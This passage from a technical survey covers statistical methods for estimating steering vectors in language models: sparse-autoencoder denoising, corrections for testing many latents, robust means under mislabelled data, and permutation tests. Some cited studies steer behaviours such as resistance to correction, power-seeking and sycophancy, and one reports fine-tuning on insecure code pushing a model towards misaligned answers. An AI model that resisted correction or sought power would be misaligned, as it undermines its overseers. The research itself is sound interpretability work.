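Computing $\hat d$ first and then passing it through the encoder gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They encoded a corrigibility vector from Gemma 2 2B and got almost the same list of latents as for a vector of zeros. The strongest latent had a value of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, where it can only come from the encoder's bias $b_{\text{enc}}$. The bias offsets the large component that all activations share, but subtracting the two means has already removed that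 component from $\hat d$, and lengthening the vector doesn't restore it.

The encoder also can't output negative values. Of the latents active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the side without the behaviour, so their true coefficients in the difference are negative. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation first and subtracting afterwards, which avoids both problems. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a separate autoencoder on steering vectors, with no bias in the decoder.

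### SDCV: amplifying the latents that differ most

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, built a correction on this basis, which they call SDCV. They encode the last-token activation of every text and give each latent the score

$$s_j = \frac{|\bar a_j^+ - \bar a_j^-|}{\sigma_{j+}^2 + \sigma_{j-}^2},$$

where the denominator adds the latent's variances in the two sets. They multiply the $k$ latents with the highest scores by a factor $m$ in every text and leave the others as they are. Then they decode the result, add back each text's original reconstruction error, and compute the difference of means (or a linear probe) from the rebuilt activations.

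Because decoding is linear, the new difference of means is

$$\hat d_{\text{SDCV}} = \hat d + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Delta_j w_j.$$

SDCV therefore removes nothing. It makes the vector longer, so the noise is a smaller share of it. With $m$ between 10 and 100, the effect can be almost the same as removal. If the selected latents contribute a part of length 3 and everything else contributes a perpendicular part of length 9.5, a factor of 20 gives the new vector a cosine of 0.99 with the selected part, so its quality depends on how well the latents were selected.

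A weakness of the score is that it depends on the scale of a latent's values, because it divides by a variance, whereas a t statistic divides by a standard error. If two latents are identical except that one's values are ten times as large, their t statistics are equal, but the larger latent's score is a tenth of the other's.

Zhao and colleagues tested SDCV on six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They defined the success rate as how much steering increased the share of outputs with the target behaviour. The table gives this rate in percentage points for the difference of means.

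| Concept | Llama, raw | Llama, SDCV | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

In the version published in 2026, Zhao and colleagues summarise the improvement as 4% to 16%. The Llama results fit that range, including gains of 4 to 14 points for linear probes, except for the 2-point gain on corrigibility. In Gemma, the average gain for the difference of means was only 1 point.

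Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so a gain of 6 points means three more successes. SDCV also had more chances to do well, because Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$ for Llama, and they list no separate prompts for choosing among the 35 combinations. When the true rate is 40%, a rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard deviation of 7 points. If all 35 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would then look about 15 points better than it is. The errors are surely correlated, which makes this bias smaller, but it could still account for much of a typical gain of 6 points.

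As a counterfactual test, Zhao and colleagues also amplified the latents outside the top $k$, using linear probes for three of the concepts and factors of 20 to 100. Success generally fell as the factor grew, so the selected latents seem more useful than the rest. In some cases it stayed about the same, which they attribute to parts of the concept lying outside the top $k$. Some of the latents that SDCV treats as noise therefore carry part of the concept.

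### Choosing latents by meaning when data are scarce

With few examples, the average differences are too noisy to rank latents reliably. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, work with 50 contrast pairs and select latents by meaning instead. They start with every latent that is more active, on average, on the texts with the behaviour. A language model then classifies each latent as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour, based on a short description of the latent. For five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it classified an average of 7.6 latents as relevant and 104 as irrelevant.

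They combine the directions of the irrelevant latents into a noise vector. Then they search the rest of the autoencoder for latents whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant latents and not those of the irrelevant ones, and average the directions of the best matches into a useful vector. The final direction is

$$v' = \alpha_1 \hat d - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}.$$

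With the difference of means, an average of 45.6% of outputs showed the target behaviour. Subtracting the noise vector alone raised this to 49.2%, adding the useful vector alone raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding information about the concept that the 50 pairs did not contain.

The weights in the noise vector may explain why denoising contributed less. Wang and colleagues weight each irrelevant latent by its average activation on the texts with the behaviour, rather than by the difference $\Delta_j$. A latent with averages of 10 and 9.9 in the two sets contributes only 0.1 to $\hat d$, but its weight in the noise vector is proportional to 10. Subtracting that vector can therefore overcorrect the estimate. Subtracting $\Delta_j w_j$ for each irrelevant latent would remove exactly what it contributed.

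Wang and colleagues tuned the multipliers for each behaviour. For corrigibility, they report success rates between 86% and 98% across 25 combinations of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. The headline result is 98%, but the median is 90%, and the difference of means alone gives 86%. A researcher who fixes the multipliers in advance should expect a gain closer to 4 points than to 12.

Selecting latents by meaning can remove a prompt artefact, which no statistical test can do. If A is always the answer that shows the behaviour, a latent for the letter A differs strongly between the two sets and passes any test, but a reader of its description would reject it. However, descriptions of what a latent does can be wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Gemma-2-2B against a latent that they had labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Disclaimers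 fell from 97% of answers to 61%, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect.

### Thousands of tests at once

An autoencoder with 16,384 latents requires 16,384 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 819 latents would appear to differ between the two sets even if none did. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. A latent then has to differ by about 4.7 standard errors instead of 2, so the test misses many real differences.

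Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents, is less strict. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher computes a p-value for each latent (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the latent doesn't really differ) and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a target rate $q$ and $M$ latents, they find the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $qi/M$, and select every latent up to that rank. With a target of 10%, selecting 200 of 16,384 latents requires the 200th p-value to be at most 0.0012. About 20 latents would fall below that level by chance alone, which is 10% of 200. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

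*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no relation to the label once the real latents are known. Enkhbayar fitted one sparse classifier to 512 latents and their knockoffs, then subtracted the absolute weight of each knockoff from that of its real latent. For a latent with no real effect, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative differences estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. With sentiment labels, the small model Pythia-70M and a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

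Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also go unselected because the test lacks power or because the latent is redundant, since the classifier measures what each latent adds to the others. Leaving out redundant latents suits a researcher who wants to detect the concept, but they still belong in the difference of means if the concept shifts them. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which excluded rarely active ones. Finally, the guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped approximation even though latents are often exactly zero.

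A permutation test does not require this approximation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, with answers to practical requests, such as recipes. Among about 32,000 latents in Qwen3-1.7B, the largest difference in average activation was 31.55. They shuffled the texts between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time to form the null distribution. These maxima had a mean of 1.43, and none reached 31.55, so the p-value is below 0.005.

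Taking the maximum deals with the number of latents automatically, because every shuffle gives all of them the same chance to produce a large value by luck. It also preserves the correlations between them. A researcher can go on to compare each latent with the 95th percentile of the maxima, which limits the chance of any false positive to about 5%. (The same shuffling can test a direction as a whole.)

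The shuffle has to match how the data were sampled. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 100 answers to each of 20 prompts per group, and they note that answers to the same prompt are not independent. Shuffling single answers treats them as independent, which makes the null distribution too narrow. In the worst case, where all answers to a prompt activate the latents identically, the shuffled maxima would be about ten times as large, with a mean of about 14. The observed 31.55 would still be unusual, but far less so. Shuffling whole prompts would avoid the problem. For contrast pairs, the equivalent is swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

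How strict the correction should be depends on its purpose. In the example with 40 informative coordinates, the cut at three standard errors also kept about 11 uninformative ones, a false discovery rate of 22%. That rate is too high for a list of the components that carry the concept, but the direction still had a cosine of 0.995. Tibshirani and colleagues likewise chose their cut to minimise classification errors rather than to reach a significance level.

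### What selection can lose or distort

A direction built only from latents lacks whatever part of the concept is in the reconstruction error. If the latents capture 71% of the squared length of the concept's shift and the rest is perpendicular, the cosine with the true direction can't exceed 0.84. Adding the error term back, as SDCV does, restores the missing part but also the noise in the error term.

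Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's concepts either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random directions or activation patterns scored nearly as high as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly higher for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If the learned directions are largely arbitrary, a concept may be no sparser among the latents than among the raw coordinates.

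Even a good autoencoder often splits one concept into several similar latents. Suppose a concept would shift a single latent by 8 standard errors, but four latents share it and each is active on a different quarter of the texts. Each latent then has a quarter of the average difference and roughly half the standard error, so it shifts by only about 4 standard errors. With a Bonferroni cutoff of 4.7, all four are dropped and the estimate loses the concept, despite strong evidence for it.

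Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs of such splitting. Some latents with low scores pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the concept. They therefore supplement each top-ranked latent with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, giving less similar neighbours smaller weights. With latents ranked by difference in mean activation, this raised the success rate in Llama-2-7B from 59.7% to 62.7% for sentiment and from 80.8% to 85.3% for detoxification. In Gemma-2-2B, the gains on the same tasks were below 1 percentage point.

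A latent that differs between the two sets may also have little influence on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on activations and outputs alone do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked latent for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403. The model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the activations, predicted both effects closely. A researcher who wants latents for steering should therefore check them with gradients or direct interventions.

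Finally, choosing components and estimating them from the same data makes the estimates too large. In the example where all 4,096 coordinates shift by two standard errors, the 650 that are kept have an average estimate of 3.5 standard errors. Any score computed on the same examples is inflated too. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* examines this problem, with shrunken centroids as one of its cases. The threshold with the lowest cross-validation error tends to have reached it partly by chance.

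The remedy is to select on one part of the data and estimate on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects. Splitting the data this way need not make an estimated direction less accurate. With 40 informative coordinates, selecting on 50 pairs and estimating on the other 50 gives a cosine of 0.997, slightly better than the 0.995 from using all 100 pairs for both. Some uninformative coordinates are still selected, but the unusually large values that got them selected no longer enter the estimate.

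## What if some examples are mislabelled or atypical?

Datasets contain wrong labels, garbled texts and examples of some other concept, all of which can distort the estimate. If the share of faulty examples stays the same as the dataset grows, the error they cause also stays the same, so it is a bias rather than noise. A researcher can limit this error by using a robust mean, an average that restricts the influence of unusual examples, or by finding and correcting the faulty examples.

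### How one extreme activation moves a mean

An example at distance $L$ from the others moves the average of $n$ examples by about $L/n$, and $L$ can be arbitrarily large. In the running example, the concept shifts activations by 10, and a typical pair difference lies about 50 from the mean. If one pair difference out of 100 lies 1,000 away, it moves the average by about 10, as much as the concept does.

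Some models produce activations extreme enough to distort the mean. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the mean activation with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The two agreed closely in 15 of 19 models. In the other four (two image models and two text encoders), a few tokens with extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these four, the mean also pointed in a different direction, with a cosine similarity to the geometric median of 0.29 to 0.72. Trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians gave almost the same result as the geometric median, so these simpler methods are enough when the outliers are few and very large.

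In a difference of means, such tokens mainly add noise if they are equally common in both sets.

### Why a coordinate-wise median is a weak remedy

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. One extreme example can barely move it, but a group of moderate outliers can move it further.

Taking the median in each coordinate can give a worse estimate than the ordinary mean. Suppose 10% of the pair differences in the running example form a tight cluster, one standard deviation (0.78) above the mean of the rest in every coordinate. If the other values are normally distributed, the cluster shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.11, in each coordinate, which gives an error of length 7 over 4,096 coordinates. The cluster shifts the ordinary mean by 0.1 standard deviations per coordinate, which gives an error of length 5.

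*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median grows in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of outliers and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The geometric median has the same weakness.

Distance from the centre doesn't distinguish such a cluster from ordinary examples either. The cluster lies 50 away, as does almost every ordinary example, because thousands of small deviations add up to nearly the same total for each one. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) uses this fact to show that discarding points beyond a distance threshold can also leave an error proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

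### Trimming, grouping and discarding distant examples

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each extreme of each coordinate and averages the rest. Like the median, it can still leave a small error in every coordinate.

Median-of-means splits the examples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, coordinate by coordinate. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) analyses it for data with occasional very large values. Each such value distorts only its own group's average, and the median changes little if only a minority of the averages are distorted. The method works less well when faults are common. If 10% of 800 examples are faulty, each of ten random groups contains about eight of them, so all the group averages and their median shift by about the same amount.

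Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, start from a rough centre $\kappa$, which they compute by median-of-means on part of the sample. They then find the $t$ examples farthest from $\kappa$ and return

$$\hat\mu = \kappa + \frac1n\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} (x_i - \kappa).$$

The sum leaves out the distant examples and those used to compute $\kappa$. One later version drops the distant examples and averages the rest, while another gives examples outside a central region less weight the farther out they lie.

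Lee and Valiant's guarantee covers independent samples with occasional large values, but not contaminated data. Even at its loosest settings, it requires about 28 billion examples, though they did not try to optimise the constants. The justification for using the method on a few hundred activations is therefore experimental.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tests ways to estimate a mean from partly corrupted data with few examples relative to the number of dimensions. In one experiment with 500 points in 500 dimensions, 10% of the points were outliers, clustered about as far from the centre as a typical clean point. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.47. Quantum entropy scoring, which discards points that contribute to unusually large variance in some directions, reduced this to 1.04, about the error of averaging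 only the clean points, but only after its threshold was modified. The original threshold assumed many more examples than dimensions, so ordinary sampling noise exceeded it and the method kept discarding points, raising the error to 20.81.

Median-of-means also did surprisingly well in this kind of test. This could happen if the outliers were stored together and fell into the same few groups, but random grouping can't explain it.

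Anderson and Phillips also averaged embeddings of the word "field" from four language models, using sentences about farmland contaminated with sentences about fields of study. Quantum entropy scoring nearly recovered the clean average in all four models, and a version of Lee–Valiant did so in three. On clean sentences, no method was significantly better than the ordinary mean.

### What contamination does to steering

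Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested these methods on feature directions in three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) for six behaviours, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and resistance to correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 contrast pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. They corrupted a share of the training pairs by swapping the two labels, or by replacing the pairs with random strings of characters or with pairs for another behaviour. They measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour.

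Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the examples were contaminated. Above 20%, random text had little effect, but swapped labels substantially impaired steering for most behaviours. Contamination with pairs for another behaviour could weaken the intended effect and introduce the other behaviour.

Lee–Valiant recovered much of the loss. With up to 30% random text, its results were indistinguishable from those with clean data. With swapped labels, they were close to the clean results except at 40% contamination. It also worked well when the other behaviour's vector pointed roughly the opposite way, but it was less reliable when the two vectors were similar. In one case, it discarded correct examples instead of contaminating ones and moved the estimate towards the wrong behaviour.

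Most of the other robust estimators gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers at all, although it had been the best method on the word embeddings, so a method's success on one kind of activation is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Taking a robust mean of the pair differences instead of subtracting two robust means did not help either.

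Increasing the training set to 8,068 pairs made the results vary less between runs, but contamination still did about as much damage, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it.

### Why some faults shorten the vector and others turn it

The effect of contamination on an ordinary mean follows from one formula, which van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, use to study classifiers based on averages. If a share $q$ of the pairs comes from a source with mean difference $\nu$, the expected difference of means is

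$$(1-q)\mu + q\nu.$$

If both sides of a pair are random text, they have no consistent difference, so $\nu = 0$ and the expected vector shrinks to $(1-q)\mu$. A reversed pair contributes its difference with the opposite sign, so $\nu = -\mu$ and the expected vector is $(1-2q)\mu$. The concept difference falls from $\delta$ to $(1-2q)\delta$. With 20% of pairs reversed, the expected vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, and with 50% reversed it is zero.

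If the examples show another behaviour, $\nu$ points in a different direction and rotates the vector. The table shows what the formula gives for vectors of equal length, without sampling noise. "Length" is the component along the intended direction, relative to its value with clean data.

| Contaminating pairs | Length at 20% | Cosine at 20% | Length at 40% | Cosine at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
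| Random text | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Swapped labels | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Unrelated behaviour (cosine 0) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With 20% of the examples contaminated, every cosine is at least 0.97, which helps explain why steering still worked. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern. Random text and swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, while examples of other behaviours also changed its direction.

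Increasing the steering coefficient compensates for a shortened vector. With 20% of labels swapped, multiplying it by 1.67 restores the original strength. Anderson and colleagues tuned the coefficient on the clean vector and kept it fixed, so their results include a loss that retuning would have removed. For swapped labels, Lee–Valiant restored much of the length but left the angle about the same, so retuning the ordinary vector might have achieved most of the gain. Retuning can't correct a vector that has turned, because a larger coefficient also strengthens the unwanted behaviour.

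Swapped labels make the estimated direction less accurate, and retuning doesn't correct this. They shrink the shift along $\mu$ but leave the noise perpendicular to it unchanged, so if a fraction $q$ of the pairs is swapped, reaching the same accuracy takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. In the running example with 100 pairs, swapping 20% lowers the cosine with $\mu$ from 0.89 to 0.77.

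The direction is also unchanged when errors are more common on one side than the other. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes a model in which a share $a$ of the examples labelled positive are really negative and a share $b$ of those labelled negative are really positive. The difference of means is then $(1-a-b)\mu$, a multiple of $\mu$. Logistic regression is not robust in this way. van Rooyen and colleagues discuss a two-dimensional example, due to Long and Servedio, in which randomly flipping labels at any nonzero rate reduces logistic regression and similar classifiers to guessing.

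This assumes the errors are random. If annotators mislabel mainly sarcastic reviews, the difference of means for sentiment also picks up a sarcasm component. Errors can also increase the relative weight of a prompt artefact. In the earlier example, an artefact perpendicular to the concept difference and half as long limited the cosine to 0.89. Suppose that artefact comes from the template, and a text generator puts the behaviour in the wrong text in 20% of the pairs. The concept difference shrinks to 60% of its length, but the artefact keeps its full length because it still follows the label, so the limit drops to 0.77.

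### Finding faulty pairs

Correcting a label is better than limiting its influence, and the estimated direction can help to find the errors. A researcher can compute the direction from all pairs but one, then score the omitted pair by the dot product of its difference with that direction. Including the pair would pull the direction towards its own difference. In the running example with 20 of 100 pairs reversed, correct pairs score about 7.7 on average and reversed ones about −7.7, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Real activations usually vary more along the direction, so the groups would overlap more, but it still makes sense to read the lowest-scoring pairs first.

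An example with a low score may be correctly labelled but atypical. A story about quiet, controlled anger may score low because most of the other stories are about shouting. Deleting such examples narrows the concept to its most typical form.

### Limits of robust means

Robust means can't completely remove the effect of contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, even with unlimited normally distributed data, the worst-case error is at least proportional to the contaminated share $\epsilon$. Reaching that limit in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples. For the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B and 10% contamination, that is about 300,000, before any constant factor. Steering datasets usually have fewer examples than dimensions, and even the 8,068 pairs in the larger test are far too few.

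These methods also assume that the faulty examples are a minority. If 95% of the texts with the concept share an irrelevant opening phrase, a robust mean treats the phrase as typical and the other 5% of texts as outliers. Discarding those texts would slightly increase the phrase's effect on the estimated direction.

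## How can one test whether a direction is more than noise?

Subtracting two averages gives a nonzero vector even when the two sets of texts differ only by chance. A significance test compares some property of that vector, such as its length, with a null distribution, which is the distribution of values the property would take if the effect being tested were absent. Researchers use three null hypotheses, and a direction can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

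| Null hypothesis | Usual test | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets have equal mean activations | Shuffle the labels and recompute the length of the difference of means | The activations differ on average, for whatever reason |
| The direction changes behaviour no more than a random one | Steer with random directions at the same strength | The orientation of the vector matters, and not only the size of the push |
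| Something other than the concept explains the effect | Steer with directions that keep the rival explanation but not the concept | That rival explanation is not enough |

A prompt artefact is enough to make the means differ, so rejecting equal means only rules out sampling noise.

### Flipping the signs of pair differences

If the concept has no effect on the activations, the labels within each contrast pair are arbitrary, so a pair difference $d_i$ is as likely as its opposite $-d_i$. A researcher can therefore simulate this case by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random, averaging the results and recording the squared length of the average. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the null distribution.

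Take the running example with 100 pairs, in units that make the squared length of the shift $\|\mu\|^2 = 4$ and the total variance $T = 100$, so that $r$ is still 25. With the true labels, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{T}{n} = 4 + 1 = 5.$$

With random signs $\epsilon_i$, the shared shift mostly cancels, and only a hundredth of it is left:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\|d_i\|^2 = \frac{\|\mu\|^2 + T}{n} = 1.04.$$

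If the noise is equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions, the flipped values have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so an observed value near 5 is far outside their range. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which widens the distribution of flipped values. If all the noise were in 20 directions, the standard deviation would be about 0.3.

The squared length of the average difference depends on the squared lengths of the individual differences and on their dot products with one another. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences keeps the squared lengths the same but randomizes the signs of the dot products. The test therefore measures whether the differences from separate pairs tend to point the same way.

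If $B$ random flips give $k$ values at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

The extra 1 counts the true labelling, which is one of the possible sign patterns. A permutation p-value can therefore never be zero, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. With 9,999 flips, the smallest possible value is 0.0001.

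Winkler and colleagues also say that flipping signs requires the errors to be independent and symmetrically distributed, though not necessarily bell-shaped. Strictly, the null hypothesis is therefore that the pair differences are symmetric around zero, which is a little stronger than equal means.

The test can give a small p-value even when the estimate is inaccurate. Suppose the shift is so weak that $r$ is 1,000. With 100 pairs and noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the test would almost always reject equal means at the 5% level, yet the estimate would have a cosine of only 0.30 with the limiting direction. The cosine between estimates from two halves of the data is more informative about accuracy.

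A small effect can still have a small p-value. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a sign-flip test to compare the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the teaching version did on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the p-value was the lowest possible with 10,000 flips. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

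### Unmatched texts, shared topics and many layers

When the texts don't come in pairs, the researcher pools them and reassigns the labels at random, keeping each set the same size. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this procedure to compare a model's outputs before and after a change to its input. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, because the labels are interchangeable only in that case.

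This matters when the sets differ in both size and variance. Suppose 20 texts with the concept have a total variance of 100, 200 texts without it have a total variance of 25, and the true means are equal. The squared distance between the sample means is then 5.1 on average, but only about 1.8 after the labels are shuffled, because most of the texts in the small set now come from the less variable one. The test would often give a significant result even though the true means are equal. With 110 texts in each set, both values would be 1.1, so using sets of equal size largely removes the problem.

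Shuffling labels freely is also a mistake when the texts are paired. If the activations of paired texts have a correlation of 0.9, the $T$ of 100 in the running example comes from texts with a total variance of 500 each. Free shuffling breaks up the pairs, so the variation they share no longer cancels, and the average null value rises to 10. The observed value of 5 would then look unremarkable, although flipping signs within pairs shows that it is extreme.

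Dependence between pairs causes the opposite error. Suppose the 100 pairs cover ten topics, with ten pairs on each, and pairs on the same topic share 30% of their noise variance. Even with no true difference, the squared length of the average is 3.7 instead of 1. Flipping pairs one at a time gives null values around 1, so the test nearly always wrongly finds a difference. Flipping all ten pairs on a topic together preserves their shared noise and gives null values around 3.7.

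*Multi-level block permutation* describes this approach for brain-imaging data, where several measurements can come from one person. Nadaf likewise treats the prompt, not the single answer, as the unit to shuffle. Shuffling larger units leaves fewer patterns to compare. Ten topics allow 1,024 sign patterns, and because reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. With five topics it is 2/32, or 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

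Researchers often search over layers and report the best one, which makes a high score from noise alone more likely. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would require a p-value below 0.0016 at the chosen layer, which takes at least 639 flips. A less wasteful method is to apply the same flips at every layer and compare the best layer's score with the null distribution of the maximum, which the earlier test of autoencoder latents also used. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* does this with time lags in brain recordings, flipping each participant's whole curve and taking the largest t value across lags.

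Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so the squared lengths need a common scale before their maximum across layers is meaningful. One option is to divide the squared length at each layer by its average over all flips, which gives 4.8 in the running example. Rescaling separately within each shuffle can make the differences larger under random labels than under the real ones, which is why Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen kept the raw differences in their test of latents.

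### The repeated-run t-test of TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed an early test for concept directions in image classifiers. Their paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors and the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images that respond positively to the vector. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so they trained the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, the value they took to mean no relation to the class.

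The weakness of this test is that each run draws new random examples but reuses the same concept examples, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes. (That paper uses a later form of the test, which compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets.) Suppose the concept examples are just 50 random images, and their chance peculiarities give an average score of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. After 20 runs the t value is 0.9, and after 500 it is 4.5. It rises because the test counts each run as new evidence, even though the 50 images stay the same.

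In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same error in cross-validation, where repeated runs also reuse the data. They used t-tests at the 5% level to compare models with equal expected performance. Ten-fold cross-validation gave about 19% false positives when run once and 77% when repeated 30 times, and the rate approached 100% with more repetitions.

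*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) tested TCAV on concepts that should be irrelevant to a class, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. The t-test found a significant effect at every layer tried. The paper proposed a different test, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a vector on each shuffled set and compares the scores of these vectors with the real vector's score. With a Bonferroni correction, this test produced no false positives. The paper also changed the score itself, taking a full step along the vector instead of relying on the gradient. The table shows the effect of each change separately for sharks, before any correction for multiple tests.

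| Null distribution | False positives with the TCAV score | False positives with the full-step score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

It isn't certain that the classifier ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these "false" positives may be real. Still, shuffled labels were a stricter standard than random vectors on both scores, and the same difference appears in language models.

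### Random directions as a baseline for steering

A direction can pass the test of equal means and still have no special influence on the model's output. To test for influence, researchers compare steering with the estimate to steering with random vectors of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a direction that makes Qwen3-4B decline to answer. Random directions produced no clear systematic change, and the paper concludes that the effect depends on the vector's specific orientation.

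That conclusion is correct, but beating random directions is a low standard because they are nearly orthogonal to the estimate. The cosine between a random direction in $d$ dimensions and any fixed vector has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. In the Qwen model, the random directions' cosines with the abstention direction were within about 0.02 of zero.

A single random direction isn't enough either, because it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The steering vector's effect differed from the random direction's by 18 to 34 points, so the finding held, but a weaker vector might have looked effective or ineffective depending on the random direction chosen.

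Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, since the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by their side effects on neutral text. They measure these by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a small push of size $c$ along a direction $v$,

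$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one direction as for another, vectors of equal length have side effects that differ by a factor of four, and halving the push along the first makes them equal. Luo and colleagues adjusted every direction to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over neutral prompts. They used only these prompts to set the strengths, so the tuning could not favour any direction on the behaviour itself.

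### SteerCheck's main experiment

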